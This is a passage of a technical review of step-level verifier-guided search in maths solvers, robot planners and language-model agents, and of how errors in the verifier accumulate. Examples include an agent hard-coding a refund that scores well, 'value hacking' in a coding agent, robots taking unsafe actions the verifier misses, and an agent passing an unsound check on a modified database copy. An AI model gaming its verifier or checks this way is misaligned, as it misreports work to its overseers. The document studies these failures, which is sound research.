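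Measuring coverage favours repeated sampling, because it assumes that someone can recognise the one right solution among 32. Comparing equal numbers of solutions favours guided search, which writes eight candidates at every step for each solution it keeps, so each finished solution takes roughly as much text as eight unguided ones. If both methods had generated the same amount of text, repeated sampling would have caught up even sooner. The models are small by current standards, and Yu and colleagues didn't test whether larger verifiers or more training data would change the point at which repeated sampling catches up.

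*Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi, 2025) compared the final answers that each search method chose on 23 sets of maths problems, using Qwen2.5-Math-7B and its matching process reward model. Best-of-8, in which the reward model picks one of eight complete solutions, was right 72.7% of the time, compared with 71.9% for the better version of beam search and 71.2% for Monte Carlo tree search. The differences were not statistically significant, but the tree searches generated much more text. At least one of eight unguided solutions was right 79.8% of the time, so the verifier sometimes failed to pick a correct solution that the generator had found.

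The verifier was also less reliable early in a solution. The correlation between its score and the correctness of the final answer was about 0.5 near the end of a solution and 0.37 ten steps earlier. Beam search therefore discards its first candidates when the scores are least informative. Yu and colleagues found something similar when they had the generator finish each candidate once and the same verifier score the finished solution. Ranking candidates by these scores kept valid ones more often than ranking them by the scores for their unfinished versions.

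### Pruning and exploitation

A search can fail by pruning, when it discards a good path, or by exploitation, when it selects a bad path that the verifier overrates. In the web shop, the agent fails by pruning if the verifier gives the correct repair 0.55 because it looks unusual, while several ordinary but useless edits score 0.70. It fails by exploitation if the hard-coded refund scores 0.86 and beats a correct repair that the verifier scored accurately. Yu and colleagues checked whether a valid path survived, which doesn't distinguish between these failures.

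Another of their results suggests that the search often pruned valid paths because the verifier misranked many candidates. When they replaced the strict top eight with a random draw that only slightly favoured high scores, the search kept a valid path more often on every benchmark, by between 1.6% and 11.2%. A single candidate that exploited the verifier could not explain this, because it could take only one of the eight places. The top eight must often have contained many overrated candidates, perhaps with similar flaws.

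*Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* (Joo and Klabjan, 2026) analyses how a search loses every good path. A search that keeps one partial solution goes wrong as soon as one dead end outscores every partial solution that can still succeed. A beam of width b loses all good paths only if at least b dead ends outscore them all. The search can't recover from this, so its chance of still having a good path at the end is the product of its chances of keeping one at each step, as in tasks where every step has to be right.

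How well a wide beam protects a search depends on whether the verifier's errors are independent. Suppose each of 16 candidates has a 1% chance of being a dead end that outscores every good one. A search that keeps one candidate follows a dead end at 15% of steps, while a beam of four would lose all good paths only about once in 60,000 steps. But if a dead end passes its high score on to its continuations, its four continuations take all four places at the next step, so the wider beam delays the failure by only one step.

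Joo and Klabjan's experiments are consistent with this. With Phi-3.5-mini as the generator and 64 candidates, ordinary beam search solved 66.4% of 500 competition problems, and a version that also favoured dissimilar partial solutions solved 70.2%. Variety has other benefits too, so we can't infer from the gain how often similar errors filled the beam.

For an agent that acts in the world, exploitation is usually worse than pruning. If the verifier rejects the correct repair at step 12, the generator can propose it again at step 13, but if the agent carries out the hard-coded refund, the code has changed. Pruning can also lead to exploitation, because when a search has dropped every good path, the highest-scoring path left is a bad one.

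### How often to verify

*Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally Can Be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters* (Snell and colleagues, 2024) compared search methods under different compute budgets. According to later papers, whether beam search or best-of-n worked better depended on the problem and the amount of computation, and scoring candidates by simulating several further steps did not give the best performance.

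Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Optimal Verification Granularity for Compute-Efficient Test-Time Scaling*, treat beam search and best-of-n as two ends of one scale. Their search calls the verifier after every g steps, so it is beam search when g = 1 and best-of-n when g is the length of the solution. Between checks, the generator extends only the partial solutions that the verifier kept, which saves much of the computation.

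A strong generator, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, did best with a check every three steps. It reached about 88% on 500 competition problems with a quarter of the computation that beam search needed for 87.5%. The weaker Llama-3.2-3B did best on these problems with a check at every step. When Chen and colleagues used separate problems to choose g, the number of steps between checks, for each level of difficulty, Qwen scored 90.1%. Beam search scored 87.0% and best-of-n 87.6%, and each needed about twice as much computation. The effect of difficulty was less clear, because harder problems within the competition set needed more frequent checks, but on AIME, a harder contest, less frequent checks often did better.

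Checking less often probably helps partly because many checks add nothing. With one verifier, more than half of the score changes over two steps were smaller than 1% of the score range. Differences that small are mostly noise, so they are a poor basis for selection.

Step-level checks can still work very well when the verifier is much stronger than the generator. *LATTS* (Uscidda, Trager and colleagues, 2025) paired the generator Llama 3.2 1B with a 7-billion-parameter process reward model. One version of the method accepts each proposed step with a probability equal to its score, otherwise samples again, and can go back or start over after repeated rejections. The LATTS methods matched the best accuracy of beam search with about a fiftieth of the generated text. This measure leaves out the computation used by the verifier, which is seven times the size of the generator, so the real reduction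 in computation is smaller.

Accepting steps with a probability set by their scores also amplifies the verifier's errors less than always taking the highest-scoring one. If the average candidate scores 0.5, this makes an exploit with a perfect score at most twice as likely as it would be without selection, ignoring what happens after repeated rejections. Best-of-16 makes it almost 16 times as likely.

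Chang and colleagues also report gains from step-level search with a strong process reward model. Their method combines tree search with rewriting low-scoring steps. With it, a 3-billion-parameter model scored 51.5% on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, compared with 49.1% for a 7-billion-parameter model trained to reason. They ran each experiment once, and the 2.4-point difference amounts to about five questions.

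If the web shop agent checked only every third step, it would make 17 selections in a run instead of 50, and the bound on its selection pressure would fall from 92 nats to 31. But it would also carry out 33 edits that no verifier had compared with alternatives. An agent in a live system may be unable to undo the effects of unchecked steps, whereas in written mathematics a later check can discard them without consequence.

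## Experiments with robots that pick the best-scored action at every step

Like the web shop agent, a robot works in a closed loop, where each action it chooses changes the situation for the next choice. If it knocks over a cup, it has to carry on with the cup on its side.

Robot experiments also let researchers measure true value, at least in simulation. This is harder on a physical robot, as Wan, Yue and colleagues (2026) explain in *No Free Checker*, a survey of about 150 robot verifiers, because someone has to infer success from imperfect sensors and every trial takes real time. A simulator records the exact position of every object, so a short program can check whether the robot reached its goal. A researcher can also save the simulated scene, try a candidate action, restore the scene and try the next one. This shows what each candidate would have done, including those the robot didn't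 choose. The researcher can also give the verifier a known error and leave everything else unchanged.

Two preprints from November 2026 use these advantages to test selection at every step. One adds known errors to an accurate verifier, and the other uses verifiers trained on human preferences.

### Up to 75 candidates and a verifier with known errors

*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used as its generator π0.5, a vision-language-action model that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. The model controlled a simulated arm on 60 tasks from *LIBERO-Safety* (2026), a benchmark in which the arm has to handle everyday objects without hitting obstacles or simulated human hands.

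A run lasted at most 200 control steps. Every five steps, the model proposed between 1 and 75 short movements, the verifier scored them, and the arm carried out the one with the best score. A full-length run therefore contained 40 selections.

The verifier was a copy of the simulator that predicted the result of each candidate over the next five control steps. Half of the score penalized predicted safety violations, and the other half rewarded progress, such as grasping an object or moving it towards its goal. The researchers gave this copy one of three errors: random noise of about 10 cm in the predicted object positions, a predicted arm that responded too weakly to commands, or one that responded too strongly. The real simulation stayed correct, so the errors could affect the run only through the choice of action. For comparison, a perfect verifier used the correct simulator but also looked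 only five control steps ahead.

The table shows the results over all 60 tasks. Safe completion means that the arm finished the task without any violation.

| Verifier | Candidates | Safe completion | Runs with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 43.8% | 10.3% |
| Perfect | 75 | 49.8% | 4.5% |
| Faulty, average of all three errors | 75 | 47.0% | 9.1% |
| Noisy positions | 75 | 44.5% | 9.8% |
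| Arm too weak | 75 | 48.7% | 7.8% |
| Arm too strong | 75 | 47.8% | 9.5% |

On average, selection with a faulty verifier did no harm. It achieved about half of the perfect verifier's gain in safe completion, but only about a fifth of its reduction in violations. The result for violations is more reliable because, with 600 runs per verifier, chance could explain the 2.8-point difference in safe completion but is unlikely to explain a violation rate twice as high.

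The result for noisy positions fits the bell-curve model of a single selection. Large random errors made the scores far too high and selection almost useless, but not harmful on average. Moving an object 10 cm closer to its goal earns the full score for that kind of progress, so a 10 cm position error can give a useless movement the full score. With 75 candidates, the chosen actions had an average score of 0.190, but the same actions averaged only 0.020 in the correct simulator. The arm still did about as well as it did without selection.

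In some groups of tasks, more candidates made the results worse. On the hardest human-safety tasks, with a verifier that overestimated the arm's strength, safe completion fell from 82% with 30 candidates to 70% with 75, and violations rose from 10% to 18%. When the arm had to hand over a can of soda and the predicted positions were noisy, its success rate fell from 50% with 5 candidates to 10% with 75.

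These declines, from 41 to 35 successes in 50 runs and from 5 to 1 in 10, rest on few runs, and Khattar and colleagues chose the examples after seeing the results. When they increased the number of runs per task from 10 to 18, the decline on the human-safety tasks remained, from 77% to 64%, but a similar decline on obstacle-avoidance tasks weakened. Other groups of runs showed no steady decline. With noisy positions, safe completion on the same human-safety tasks fell from 56% to 48% and then returned to 56% as the number of candidates grew.

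The frying-pan placement task is the clearest example of a verifier rewarding the wrong actions. As the number of candidates increased from 5 to 75, the average score of the chosen actions rose from 0.119 to 0.196, while their value in the correct simulator fell from 0.004 to −0.001. The arm almost never completed the task, although it succeeded 100% of the time with a perfect verifier. The generator must therefore have proposed suitable movements that the faulty verifier failed to pick. *Beyond Visual Quality* (2026), a study of robot planning, also distinguishes between having a good candidate and recognising it.

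### Unsafe actions that the verifier passes

A robot can choose an unsafe action even when the verifier predicts the violation, because the expected progress may outweigh the penalty. This can happen even with a perfect verifier, so an unsafe action counts as an exploit only if the verifier predicted no violation.

Khattar and colleagues counted such exploits in ten runs of each of the 40 easier tasks. For noisy positions, they took decisions recorded with 75 candidates and worked out which action a stricter rule would have chosen from the first 5, the first 10, and so on. The rule discards every candidate with a predicted violation and picks the remaining one with the most predicted progress. It chose an unsafe action in 95 decisions when given 5 candidates and in 161 when given all 75.

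The situations and candidates came from the same recordings, so differences between runs can't explain the increase. The result also shows the weakness of a safety filter that relies on the same verifier. The filter removes the violations that the verifier predicts, and the search then has more chances to find one that the verifier misses.

Part of the increase may come from how the researchers counted. With 5 candidates, the rule found no action that looked safe in 268 decisions, which the researchers left out. With 75 candidates it always found one, so the larger count includes additional situations that were probably more dangerous than average. Exploits also remained rare. The runs on all 60 tasks contained about 20,000 decisions, so the 161 exploits are probably little more than 1% of the decisions on these 40 tasks. Even so, this amounts to one exploit in every two or three runs.

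When the verifier mispredicted the arm's response, exploits also increased with the number of candidates, rising from 17 to 50 with a weak arm and from 16 to 42 with a strong one. These figures come from separate runs for each number of candidates, so they include any effect of earlier choices on later situations.

With all three errors, more candidates also led to more runs with at least two exploits. Independent mistakes would produce an increase too, so this does not show that one mistake leads to another. If 17 exploits were spread at random over 400 runs, on average fewer than one run would contain two or more. With 50 exploits, about three runs would. An arm already touching an obstacle may also cause a violation at several decisions in a row. Khattar and colleagues note that their count need not match the number of separate contacts.

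### Planning with a learned verifier

Bakshi and Bose (2026), in *Goodhart in the Planner*, studied verifiers that had learned from comparisons between pairs of recorded robot movements. Their planner starts from a cloned policy, a controller trained to copy recorded behaviour. At every control step, the planner works as follows:

```
plan    ← what the cloned policy would do over the next 20 control steps
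repeat 256 times
    candidate ← plan + random changes
    score     ← verifier's total for the candidate's predicted course
average the candidates, with more weight on high scores
carry out only the first action of this average
```

Researchers call this method model predictive path integral control, or MPPI. The temperature setting determines how much extra weight high scores get. Many candidates influence the result in a gentle search, but in a very hard search the planner practically follows the single best-scored one, so it becomes best-of-256. Bakshi and Bose gave the planner the correct simulator for predicting each candidate's course, so that prediction errors could not cause a failure.

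The two researchers tested two walking robots, the Cheetah and the Hopper, with 2,000 comparisons by crowd workers. They also tested a robot arm that had to open a drawer or slide a plate. For the arm, the comparisons came either from a program that imitates an imperfect human judge or from the researchers themselves, who didn't know which clip was better. The table gives the average true return, which is the total reward over a run according to the real objective.

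| | Cheetah | Hopper | Drawer, 500 synthetic labels | Drawer, 300 human labels | Plate, 500 synthetic labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloned policy alone | 412 | 502 | 898 | 898 | 1,111 |
| Perfect verifier, hard search | 980 | 396 | 1,090 | 1,090 | 1,139 |
| Learned verifier, gentle search | 480 | 468 | 707 | 851 | 950 |
| Learned verifier, hard search | 262 | 356 | 504 | 216 | 436 |

With a learned verifier, hard search did worse than both gentle search and the cloned policy alone on all of these tasks. The largest loss was on the drawer task with human labels, where hard search's return was 76% lower than the cloned policy's. The arm opened the drawer in none of 20 runs with hard search, while the cloned policy opened it in all 10 runs.

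The perfect verifier shows how much of this comes from the learned verifier. On the Cheetah and both arm tasks, hard search with true rewards improved on the cloned policy. On the Hopper it did worse, because the robot often fell later in the run and the 20-step plans were too short to include the fall. Part of the Hopper's loss therefore comes from the length of the plans.

The arm tasks were also a difficult test for any search, because the cloned policy's return was already close to the best possible. More labels helped on the drawer task, where hard search with 2,000 synthetic labels reached a return of 948, slightly above the cloned policy. With the same number of labels, it reached only 319 on the plate task.

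Bakshi and Bose also tried ordinary best-of-n, with noisy copies of the cloned policy's next action as candidates. Executing one noisy copy without selection gave a return of 755 on the drawer task and 878 on the plate task. When a verifier trained on 500 comparisons chose among 16 or more candidates, the returns fell to 530 and 375. On the plate task, even choosing among 4 candidates was worse than executing a single noisy copy. With a verifier trained on 2,000 comparisons, selection was better than a single noisy copy for every n they tried.

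Hard search still did worse than gentle search when the planner used a learned model of the robot's movements instead of the correct simulator. Returns fell from 377 with gentle search to 255 with hard search on the Cheetah, and from 842 to 650 on the drawer. Most of these figures are averages of only 10 to 20 runs, enough to establish the largest drops but not the smaller differences.

### Why held-out accuracy gave no warning

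The usual check on such a verifier is its held-out accuracy, the share of comparisons left out of its training that it predicts correctly. The verifier trained on one researcher's 300 drawer comparisons had the highest held-out accuracy, 97%, but hard search also exploited it the most.

The human labels were accurate but incomplete. The researcher couldn't decide which clip was better in 55 of the 300 pairs. Bakshi and Bose therefore trained three further verifiers on the same pairs, with the correct order as labels:

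| Training comparisons, in the correct order | Drawer opened |
|---|---|
| All 300 pairs | 6 of 10 runs |
| All but 55 random pairs | 6 of 10 runs |
| All but the 55 undecided pairs | 0 of 10 runs |

So neither the smaller number of comparisons nor wrong labels can explain the failure. The verifier lacked information about close cases, which make up most of the planner's decisions because all 256 candidates are variations of the same plan. Accuracy on clear comparisons is weak evidence of accuracy on close ones.

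A better measure is the correlation ρ between the verifier's scores and the true returns of the planner's own candidates. For a gentle search, Bakshi and Bose derive

```
average gain from one selection  ≈  √2 · ρ · σ · d,     d = √KL
```

where σ is the standard deviation of the candidates' true returns and KL measures the selection pressure at that step. In eleven of thirteen settings, this slope was within 6% of the measured one. The drawer verifier trained on 500 labels had a held-out accuracy of 88%, but ρ was only 0.07, so selection with it was barely better than chance. The Hopper verifier looked poor on its labelled data, with a correlation of 0.08 per control step, but reached 0.66 on the planner's candidates. The usual tests were therefore misleading in both directions.

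Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, found a similar gap when they trained robots with a learned visual score. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the score achieved 0.85 at distinguishing successful runs from failures, but only 0.54 at distinguishing successful runs from those in which the robot opened the wrong drawer. Training made both successes and wrong openings more frequent.

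When Bakshi and Bose varied the temperature, true return over a whole run roughly followed a·d − b·d², the form that Gao, Schulman and Hilton found for single answers. Return peaked at about 1.4 nats for the Cheetah and 1.0 nats for the Hopper. It fell from the start on the drawer and plate tasks with 500 labels, and it rose throughout on a window-opening task. Here too, d describes one selection, not the whole run. The same pressure raised return on one task and lowered it on another, so no fixed limit on KL divergence would suit them all.

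### What each step adds to the final return

Bakshi and Bose also split the result of a whole run into contributions from its steps. If the simulator has no randomness, then

```
final return − cloned policy's return
    =  sum over steps of ( selection − noise + averaging + horizon )
```

The terms have the following meanings, with true return measured over the next 20 control steps unless stated otherwise:

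- Selection: how much better the candidates favoured by the planner are than the average candidate. A perfect verifier makes this positive, while a misleading one can make it negative.
- Noise: how much worse the average candidate is than the cloned policy's own plan, because of the random changes.
- Averaging: how much better or worse the weighted average of the candidates is than the candidates that go into it. In a very hard search this term disappears, because a single candidate gets all the weight.
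- Horizon: the effect of the first action on the rest of the run, minus the effect of the averaged plan on the next 20 control steps. To measure the first effect, one assumes that the cloned policy takes over after that action.

For example, suppose the cloned policy's plan is worth 20.0 over the next 20 control steps and the average noisy candidate is worth 18.5, so noise subtracts 1.5. The favoured candidates are worth 19.2 on average, so selection adds 0.7. The averaged plan is worth 19.4, so averaging adds another 0.2. The planner's choice is therefore 0.6 worse than the cloned plan over the 20 steps. If its first action lowers the return of the remaining run by 1.0, the horizon term is −0.4, and the four terms sum to −1.0.

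To see why the contributions add up to the final difference, let V(t) be the return that the cloned policy would still earn if it took over at step t. An action that earns reward r changes the expected total by r + V(t+1) − V(t). When we sum these changes over a run, every V except the first cancels, which leaves the reward the robot earned minus what the cloned policy would have earned from the start. The advantages of chosen actions add up to a change in the success rate by the same rule.

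Bakshi and Bose disclose that they used Anthropic's Claude for their derivations, experiment code and text, and reviewed all of it. Readers can check this formula by hand in a few lines. Errors in the code would be harder to spot, and in the preprint they only promise to release it.

On the drawer, the selection terms summed over a run were +632 with a perfect verifier, −151 with the one trained on 500 synthetic labels, and −373 with the one trained on human labels. A negative sum means the candidates the verifier favoured were worse, on average, than random ones. The size of the sums is harder to interpret. The perfect verifier's sum of +632 is much larger than the 192 points by which its return in the table exceeded the cloned policy's, partly because the 20-step windows overlap and the same improvement can count at several steps. The other terms have to correct for this repeated counting.

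On the plate, hard search did great damage, but the selection terms stayed positive and the loss appeared in the horizon term. Over its 20 steps, a favoured plan was better than the average candidate. But the robot carried out only the first action before the planner replaced the plan, and those first actions had bad consequences later. A verifier can therefore rank the options correctly over the next 20 steps, at most points in a run, and still lead the whole run to a poor result.

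The study also gives some direct evidence that an agent's own actions can lead it into situations where the verifier is less reliable. Such evidence is still missing for language-model agents. In every task where search did harm, except the Cheetah, the verifier ranked candidates less accurately in the situations hard search reached than in those the cloned policy reached.

Rare but large errors are also a problem. When Bakshi and Bose tested individual selections, hard search gained more on average than a cautious alternative in ten of thirteen settings, but in its worst situation it lost between 1.6 and 8.0 standard deviations of true return. A planner that chooses 150 times per run has many chances to encounter such a situation.

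### When the verifier's own estimate rises or falls

A team running such a robot can't see the true return, but it can see how highly the verifier rates the movements the robot has carried out. Bakshi and Bose found that this rating was higher with hard search than with gentle search on some tasks and lower on others.

On the drawer task with 500 synthetic labels, hard search greatly increased the verifier's rating of the whole run while the true return fell. In one recorded run, the arm moved to a corner that did not appear in the training data and stayed there because the verifier rated that position highly. Bakshi and Bose interpret this as extremal failure in Manheim and Garrabrant's sense. In Zainullina and colleagues' coding agent, the verifier's scores on failed runs also rose, possibly for a similar reason.

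In the plate task, and in the drawer task with human labels, the rating and the true return fell together. The planner chose candidates with high predicted scores, but the robot never achieved those scores. This looks like the optimizer's curse, repeated at every step. In the recorded run with human labels, the arm pulled at the air about 10 cm short of the handle.

The difference matters for monitoring. If the rating falls, comparing predicted scores with achieved ones can reveal the problem, but if the verifier overrates the situations themselves, the same comparison may suggest that everything is going well. Khattar and colleagues also saw the average predicted score of the chosen actions fall on the human-safety tasks where safe completion dropped from 82% to 70%. Both explanations are tentative, and Bakshi and Bose describe the two patterns as their own reading of the results.

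Opening the window was the main exception to the harm from hard search. The arm earned 295 without search and between 375 and 392 with hard search, regardless of the number of labels. Random changes to the cloned plan lowered true return by 0.33 standard deviations, compared with 0.7 to 2.2 on the other tasks, and selection recovered 0.7 to 1.0. Search helped even though most of the situations were unlike the training data from the beginning. Unfamiliar situations therefore don't necessarily make a verifier exploitable, as long as it still ranks the available actions well.

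### Robots that do better with selection at every step

Several other experiments found clear benefits from the same kind of selection. In *RoboMonkey*, Kwok, Agia and colleagues (2025) trained a verifier on 20 million comparisons between candidate actions, using a human expert's action as the standard. With unfamiliar objects and instructions, a physical robot arm succeeded in 35% of runs without a verifier and 60% with this one. With V-GPS, an earlier learned verifier, it succeeded in 30%, only two fewer successes in 40 runs than without a verifier.

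*DiVeR* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) trains its verifier on successful and failed runs of the same generator it later judges. On ten long simulated tasks, the success rate rose from 83.5% without selection to 84.0% with 4 candidates, 87.5% with 16 and 89.3% with 32. On a physical robot, choosing among 16 candidates raised the rate from 58.3% to 71.9%.

Park and colleagues also found that the candidates hardly differ at most steps, for example while the arm moves through empty space. They differ more at a few moments, such as just before a grasp. A run with many selections may therefore contain only a few that matter, so verifier errors would have fewer chances to accumulate.

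Training the verifier on relevant mistakes seems to matter. In *Think Twice, Act Once*, agents chose among 16 actions at every step of simulated household tasks. When the verifier was a model without special training, they succeeded 64% of the time, compared with 65% without selection. After the researchers trained the same model on invented examples of failures, success rose to 71%.

These results are compatible with the declines in the two preprints. The positive experiments used at most 32 candidates per step, while the clearest declines with Khattar and colleagues' faulty simulators appeared between 30 and 75. In *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* (2026), average success on four simulated tasks was highest with 32 candidates, the largest number tested, but only marginally higher than with 8 or 16. The positive experiments also measured task success,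 whereas the faulty simulators fell furthest behind the perfect one on safety violations, and a robot can complete more tasks without becoming much safer.

### The missing comparison of short and long runs

Neither preprint isolates the effect of run length. Khattar and colleagues varied the number of candidates but kept the limit at 200 control steps. Bakshi and Bose varied the temperature and the training data but always used runs of 150 or 200 steps. Comparing short tasks with long ones would not isolate the effect either, because long tasks are usually harder in other ways.

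A researcher could instead keep the task, generator and verifier fixed and use selection for only the first 10, 20 or 40 choices, then let the generator finish the run alone. If verifier errors only add up, the harm should grow roughly in proportion to the number of selections. If early mistakes make later ones more likely, the harm should grow faster, at least until performance can fall no further. Bakshi and Bose's formula would help here because it assigns a contribution to every step, but they report the selection terms only as totals for the whole run, so readers cannot tell whether the 100th selection did more harm than the first.

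## Language-model agents with step-level search

The robot researchers could restore a simulated scene and find out what each candidate action would have done. Researchers who work with language-model agents have mostly just compared how many tasks the agent completes with and without step-level selection. Selection usually helps by that measure, and adding candidates does not clearly make an agent worse in any of the experiments below.

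### A coding agent with a trained verifier

Zainullina and colleagues tested step-level selection on 50 random problems from SWE-bench Verified. Their generator was Qwen2.5-72B, which they had trained further on its own successful runs. They trained the verifier, which started from Llama 3.1 70B, on 80,000 successful and failed runs. If a run ended without a submission, for example because the model ran out of context, they restarted the agent, up to ten times. They also used the verifier to guide GPT-4o, although its training data included no runs by that model.

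| Method | Qwen agent | GPT-4o agent |
|---|---|---|
| Generator alone | 22.8% | 22.0% |
| 4 candidates per step | 32.4% | 29.2% |
| Best of 5 runs | 32.3% | 34.0% |
| Best of 10 runs | 37.6% | not tested |
| 4 candidates per step, best of 5 runs | 40.0% | 40.0% |
| 4 candidates per step, best of 10 runs | 44.1% | not tested |

For the Qwen agent, choosing among four candidates at every step worked as well as choosing among five complete runs, and the two methods generate similar numbers of actions. Step-level selection applies much more selection pressure, with a bound of 0.64 nats per step, or 32 nats over 50 steps, compared with 0.8 nats for choosing among five runs. If harm grew in proportion to selection pressure, step-level selection should have done much worse.

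Step-level selection can also lead an agent to solutions that it rarely finds alone, which whole-run selection can't do by itself. When the Qwen agent worked without a verifier, at least one of 15 runs solved the problem in 54% of cases. With step-level selection, this rose to 62%. The advantage of adding step-level selection shrank as the number of runs grew, however, and Zainullina and colleagues suspect that both methods would eventually find the same solutions.

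They repeated the main Qwen experiments ten times, with a standard error of about one percentage point for both the generator alone and step-level selection. The improvement on these 50 problems is therefore real, but the sample is small, and the gain from step-level selection is about five problems. On all 500 problems, the Qwen agent reached 40.8% with 8 candidates per step and a choice among 15 runs. They don't report its score on the full set without search.

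Success stopped improving at 8 candidates per step, regardless of the sampling temperature, which controls how varied the candidates are. In the bell-curve model, selecting from 16 candidates should yield a 24% larger gain than selecting from 8. Zainullina and colleagues attribute the plateau to the verifier, which could no longer tell the best candidates apart. This would fit Laplace errors, where very high scores are no better evidence than fairly high ones. Alternatively, the additional candidates may have mostly repeated earlier ones.

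Weak verifiers also helped. In a version of the experiment without restarts, the Qwen agent solved 16.2% of problems alone, 20.2% and 21.0% with verifiers built on models of 7 and 8 billion parameters (about a tenth of the generator's size), and 26.8% with the usual verifier. Exploitation should show up first with weak verifiers, so it is reassuring that they improved results, at least with four candidates.

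An agent can show signs of exploiting its verifier and still succeed more often with it. This system produced the "value hacking" described at the beginning, in which the verifier's scores rose on failed runs. Whatever caused it, the agent still solved far more problems with the verifier than without it.

### A small bias repeated at every step

The clearest effect of a verifier error in these experiments came from the discount factor, which makes a reward worth less the longer it takes to arrive. Zainullina and colleagues trained verifiers with different discount factors and found that stronger discounting led to shorter runs and fewer solved problems. Reading the runs, they saw that weaker discounting kept the agent from skipping important steps, such as running tests or reproducing the bug.

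Suppose the web shop agent can either patch the refund function now, with a 50% chance of a correct fix after 5 more steps, or first reproduce the bug, with a 70% chance after 15 more steps. With a discount factor of 0.95 per step, the verifier's scores are

```
patch now             0.50 · 0.95^5    =  0.39
reproduce bug first   0.70 · 0.95^15   =  0.32
```

The agent patches the function, although reproducing the bug would be better for the company. Generating more candidates doesn't help, because the verifier consistently undervalues careful work. This bias affects the agent's choice at every step, so the run as a whole can become hasty even if no single candidate looks like an exploit.

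This kind of error is easy to find because a designer can change the discount factor and compare the results. A learned preference for tidy code or confident comments could have the same effect, but there would be no setting to change.

### A general-purpose verifier

Training a verifier on 80,000 runs is expensive. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses an ordinary language model without further training. When a model grades on a scale from 1 to 20, it assigns a probability to every grade before it outputs one. The usual judge uses only the output grade, whereas *LLM-as-a-Verifier* averages all the grades, weighted by their probabilities, and averages again over repeated evaluations and several criteria.

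For example, suppose the model gives one candidate a 60% chance of grade 15 and a 40% chance of grade 14, and another a 60% chance of 15 and a 40% chance of 17. If the judge reports the most likely grade, both get 15. If it reports the average, they get 14.6 and 15.8, so the second candidate wins. On Terminal-Bench, the usual judge produced ties in 27% of comparisons between complete runs, and the averaging method produced none.

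Kwok and colleagues mainly use this verifier to choose among complete runs, but they also tested it on individual actions:

| Benchmark | Generator | 1 candidate | 3 candidates | 9 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TauBench (customer service) | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 48.7% | 54.0% | 55.7% |
| Terminal-Bench (command line) | Gemini 3 Flash | 49.8% | 51.4% | 54.3% |

They give no margins of error. If the second row is for the current set of 89 command-line tasks, the improvement is about four tasks. That would be weak evidence on its own, but it agrees with the gains that Bhandari and colleagues measured with a different verifier on a later version of Terminal-Bench.

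The verifier still makes many mistakes. When it compared a successful run with a failed one, it scored the successful run higher in 74.7% of cases with one evaluation and 77.5% with 16. Most of the remaining mistakes are probably consistent across evaluations, so repeating the evaluation can't correct them.

Successful and failed runs can be hard to tell apart. In one task, an agent had to speed up a slow database query without changing its output. In the successful run, it waited five minutes for the original query to finish and compared the results. In the failed run, it gave up waiting, ran the original query on a copy of the database with added indexes, compared the results, and deleted the copy. Both runs contained a passed check, but only the first check was sound. Over 100 repetitions, the usual judge gave the two runs the same grade 88 times. The averaging method ranked the successful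 run higher 77 times and the failed run higher 23 times.

This would be even harder for a verifier that scores actions one by one. Copying a database before an experiment is normally good practice. The mistake is in what the agent later concludes from the copy, so the verifier would have to detect it several steps after the action that made it possible.

Kwok and colleagues propose that developers use the score to monitor an agent's progress. The rank correlation between the score and the step number was 0.85 on successful runs and 0.77 on failed runs, where 1 would mean that the score rose at every step. Rank correlation does not measure the size of the increases, so failed runs may still end with lower scores, as they did in an example the researchers show. But a verifier's scores evidently tend to rise as an agent gets more work done, whether or not the work is right. So a rising score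 on a failed run is not enough to show that the agent has exploited the verifier.

### Scores in a narrow band

Later work raises a further doubt about this verifier. In *Agent-as-a-Verifier*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) used it to score 180 complete runs, five on each of 36 tasks. They chose tasks on which some runs had passed and others had failed. Of these scores, 139 were between 0.45 and 0.55. On 14 tasks, the two highest scores were less than 0.02 apart.

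Part of this crowding probably comes from the formula. The verifier gives each run a reward R between 0 and 1, and then turns the difference between two rewards into a preference:

```
preference for run i over run j  =  1 / (1 + e^−(R_i − R_j))
```

When one run gets the highest possible reward and the other the lowest, the preference is only 0.73. A run's final score is its average preference over several comparisons, so every score lies between 0.27 and 0.73. A score of 0.55 corresponds to a lead of 0.2 in reward, a fifth of the reward scale. The scores are therefore less alike than they look, although a gap of 0.02 still means a difference in reward of less than a tenth of the scale.

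More importantly, the verifier picked a successful run in 24 of the 36 tasks. Sun and colleagues used a model whose probabilities aren't available, which removes the main feature of the original design. Kwok and colleagues' published figure, from a model whose probabilities are available, corresponds to about 28 tasks. Sun and colleagues' rival method, in which a team of verifier agents runs checks on the finished work, succeeded in 30, but it takes tens of minutes per run, while the older method takes seconds per comparison.

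These figures are for complete runs. The candidates for a single action share the same history and files, so their scores are probably even closer together. Such small differences could come mostly from random noise or from a slight but consistent preference. If they are mostly noise, step-level selection amounts to choosing at random, which wastes computation but does no harm. If they reflect a preference, the agent follows it at every step, as with the discount factor.

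### Web research

Results are less encouraging on GAIA, a benchmark of questions that usually require an agent to search the web and combine several pieces of information. In *Efficient Agents* (2025), a research team at the electronics company OPPO had GPT-4o score each candidate action, without special training for the role. The percentages that the team reports correspond to these numbers of correct answers:

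| Candidates per step | Level 1 (53 questions) | Level 2 (86) | Level 3 (26) | All (165) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37 | 43 | 8 | 88 |
| 2 | 33 | 49 | 8 | 90 |
| 4 | 38 | 40 | 11 | 89 |

Overall, selection made almost no difference. Results at the three difficulty levels moved in different directions, which looks like chance. A test of this size could easily have missed an improvement of a few percentage points.

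The verifier may also have been too weak. It was GPT-4o, while the generator appears to have been GPT-4.1, a newer model. Likewise, only a specially trained verifier helped in the household tasks of *Think Twice, Act Once*. The GAIA runs were also short, with a limit of 12 steps in the standard configuration, so they would show little about accumulation even with a better verifier.

In the experiment, using four candidates per step increased token use by about a third, from 243,000 to 325,000 per question. This is much closer to the small increase that Zainullina and colleagues expected than to the larger one that Zou and colleagues measured.

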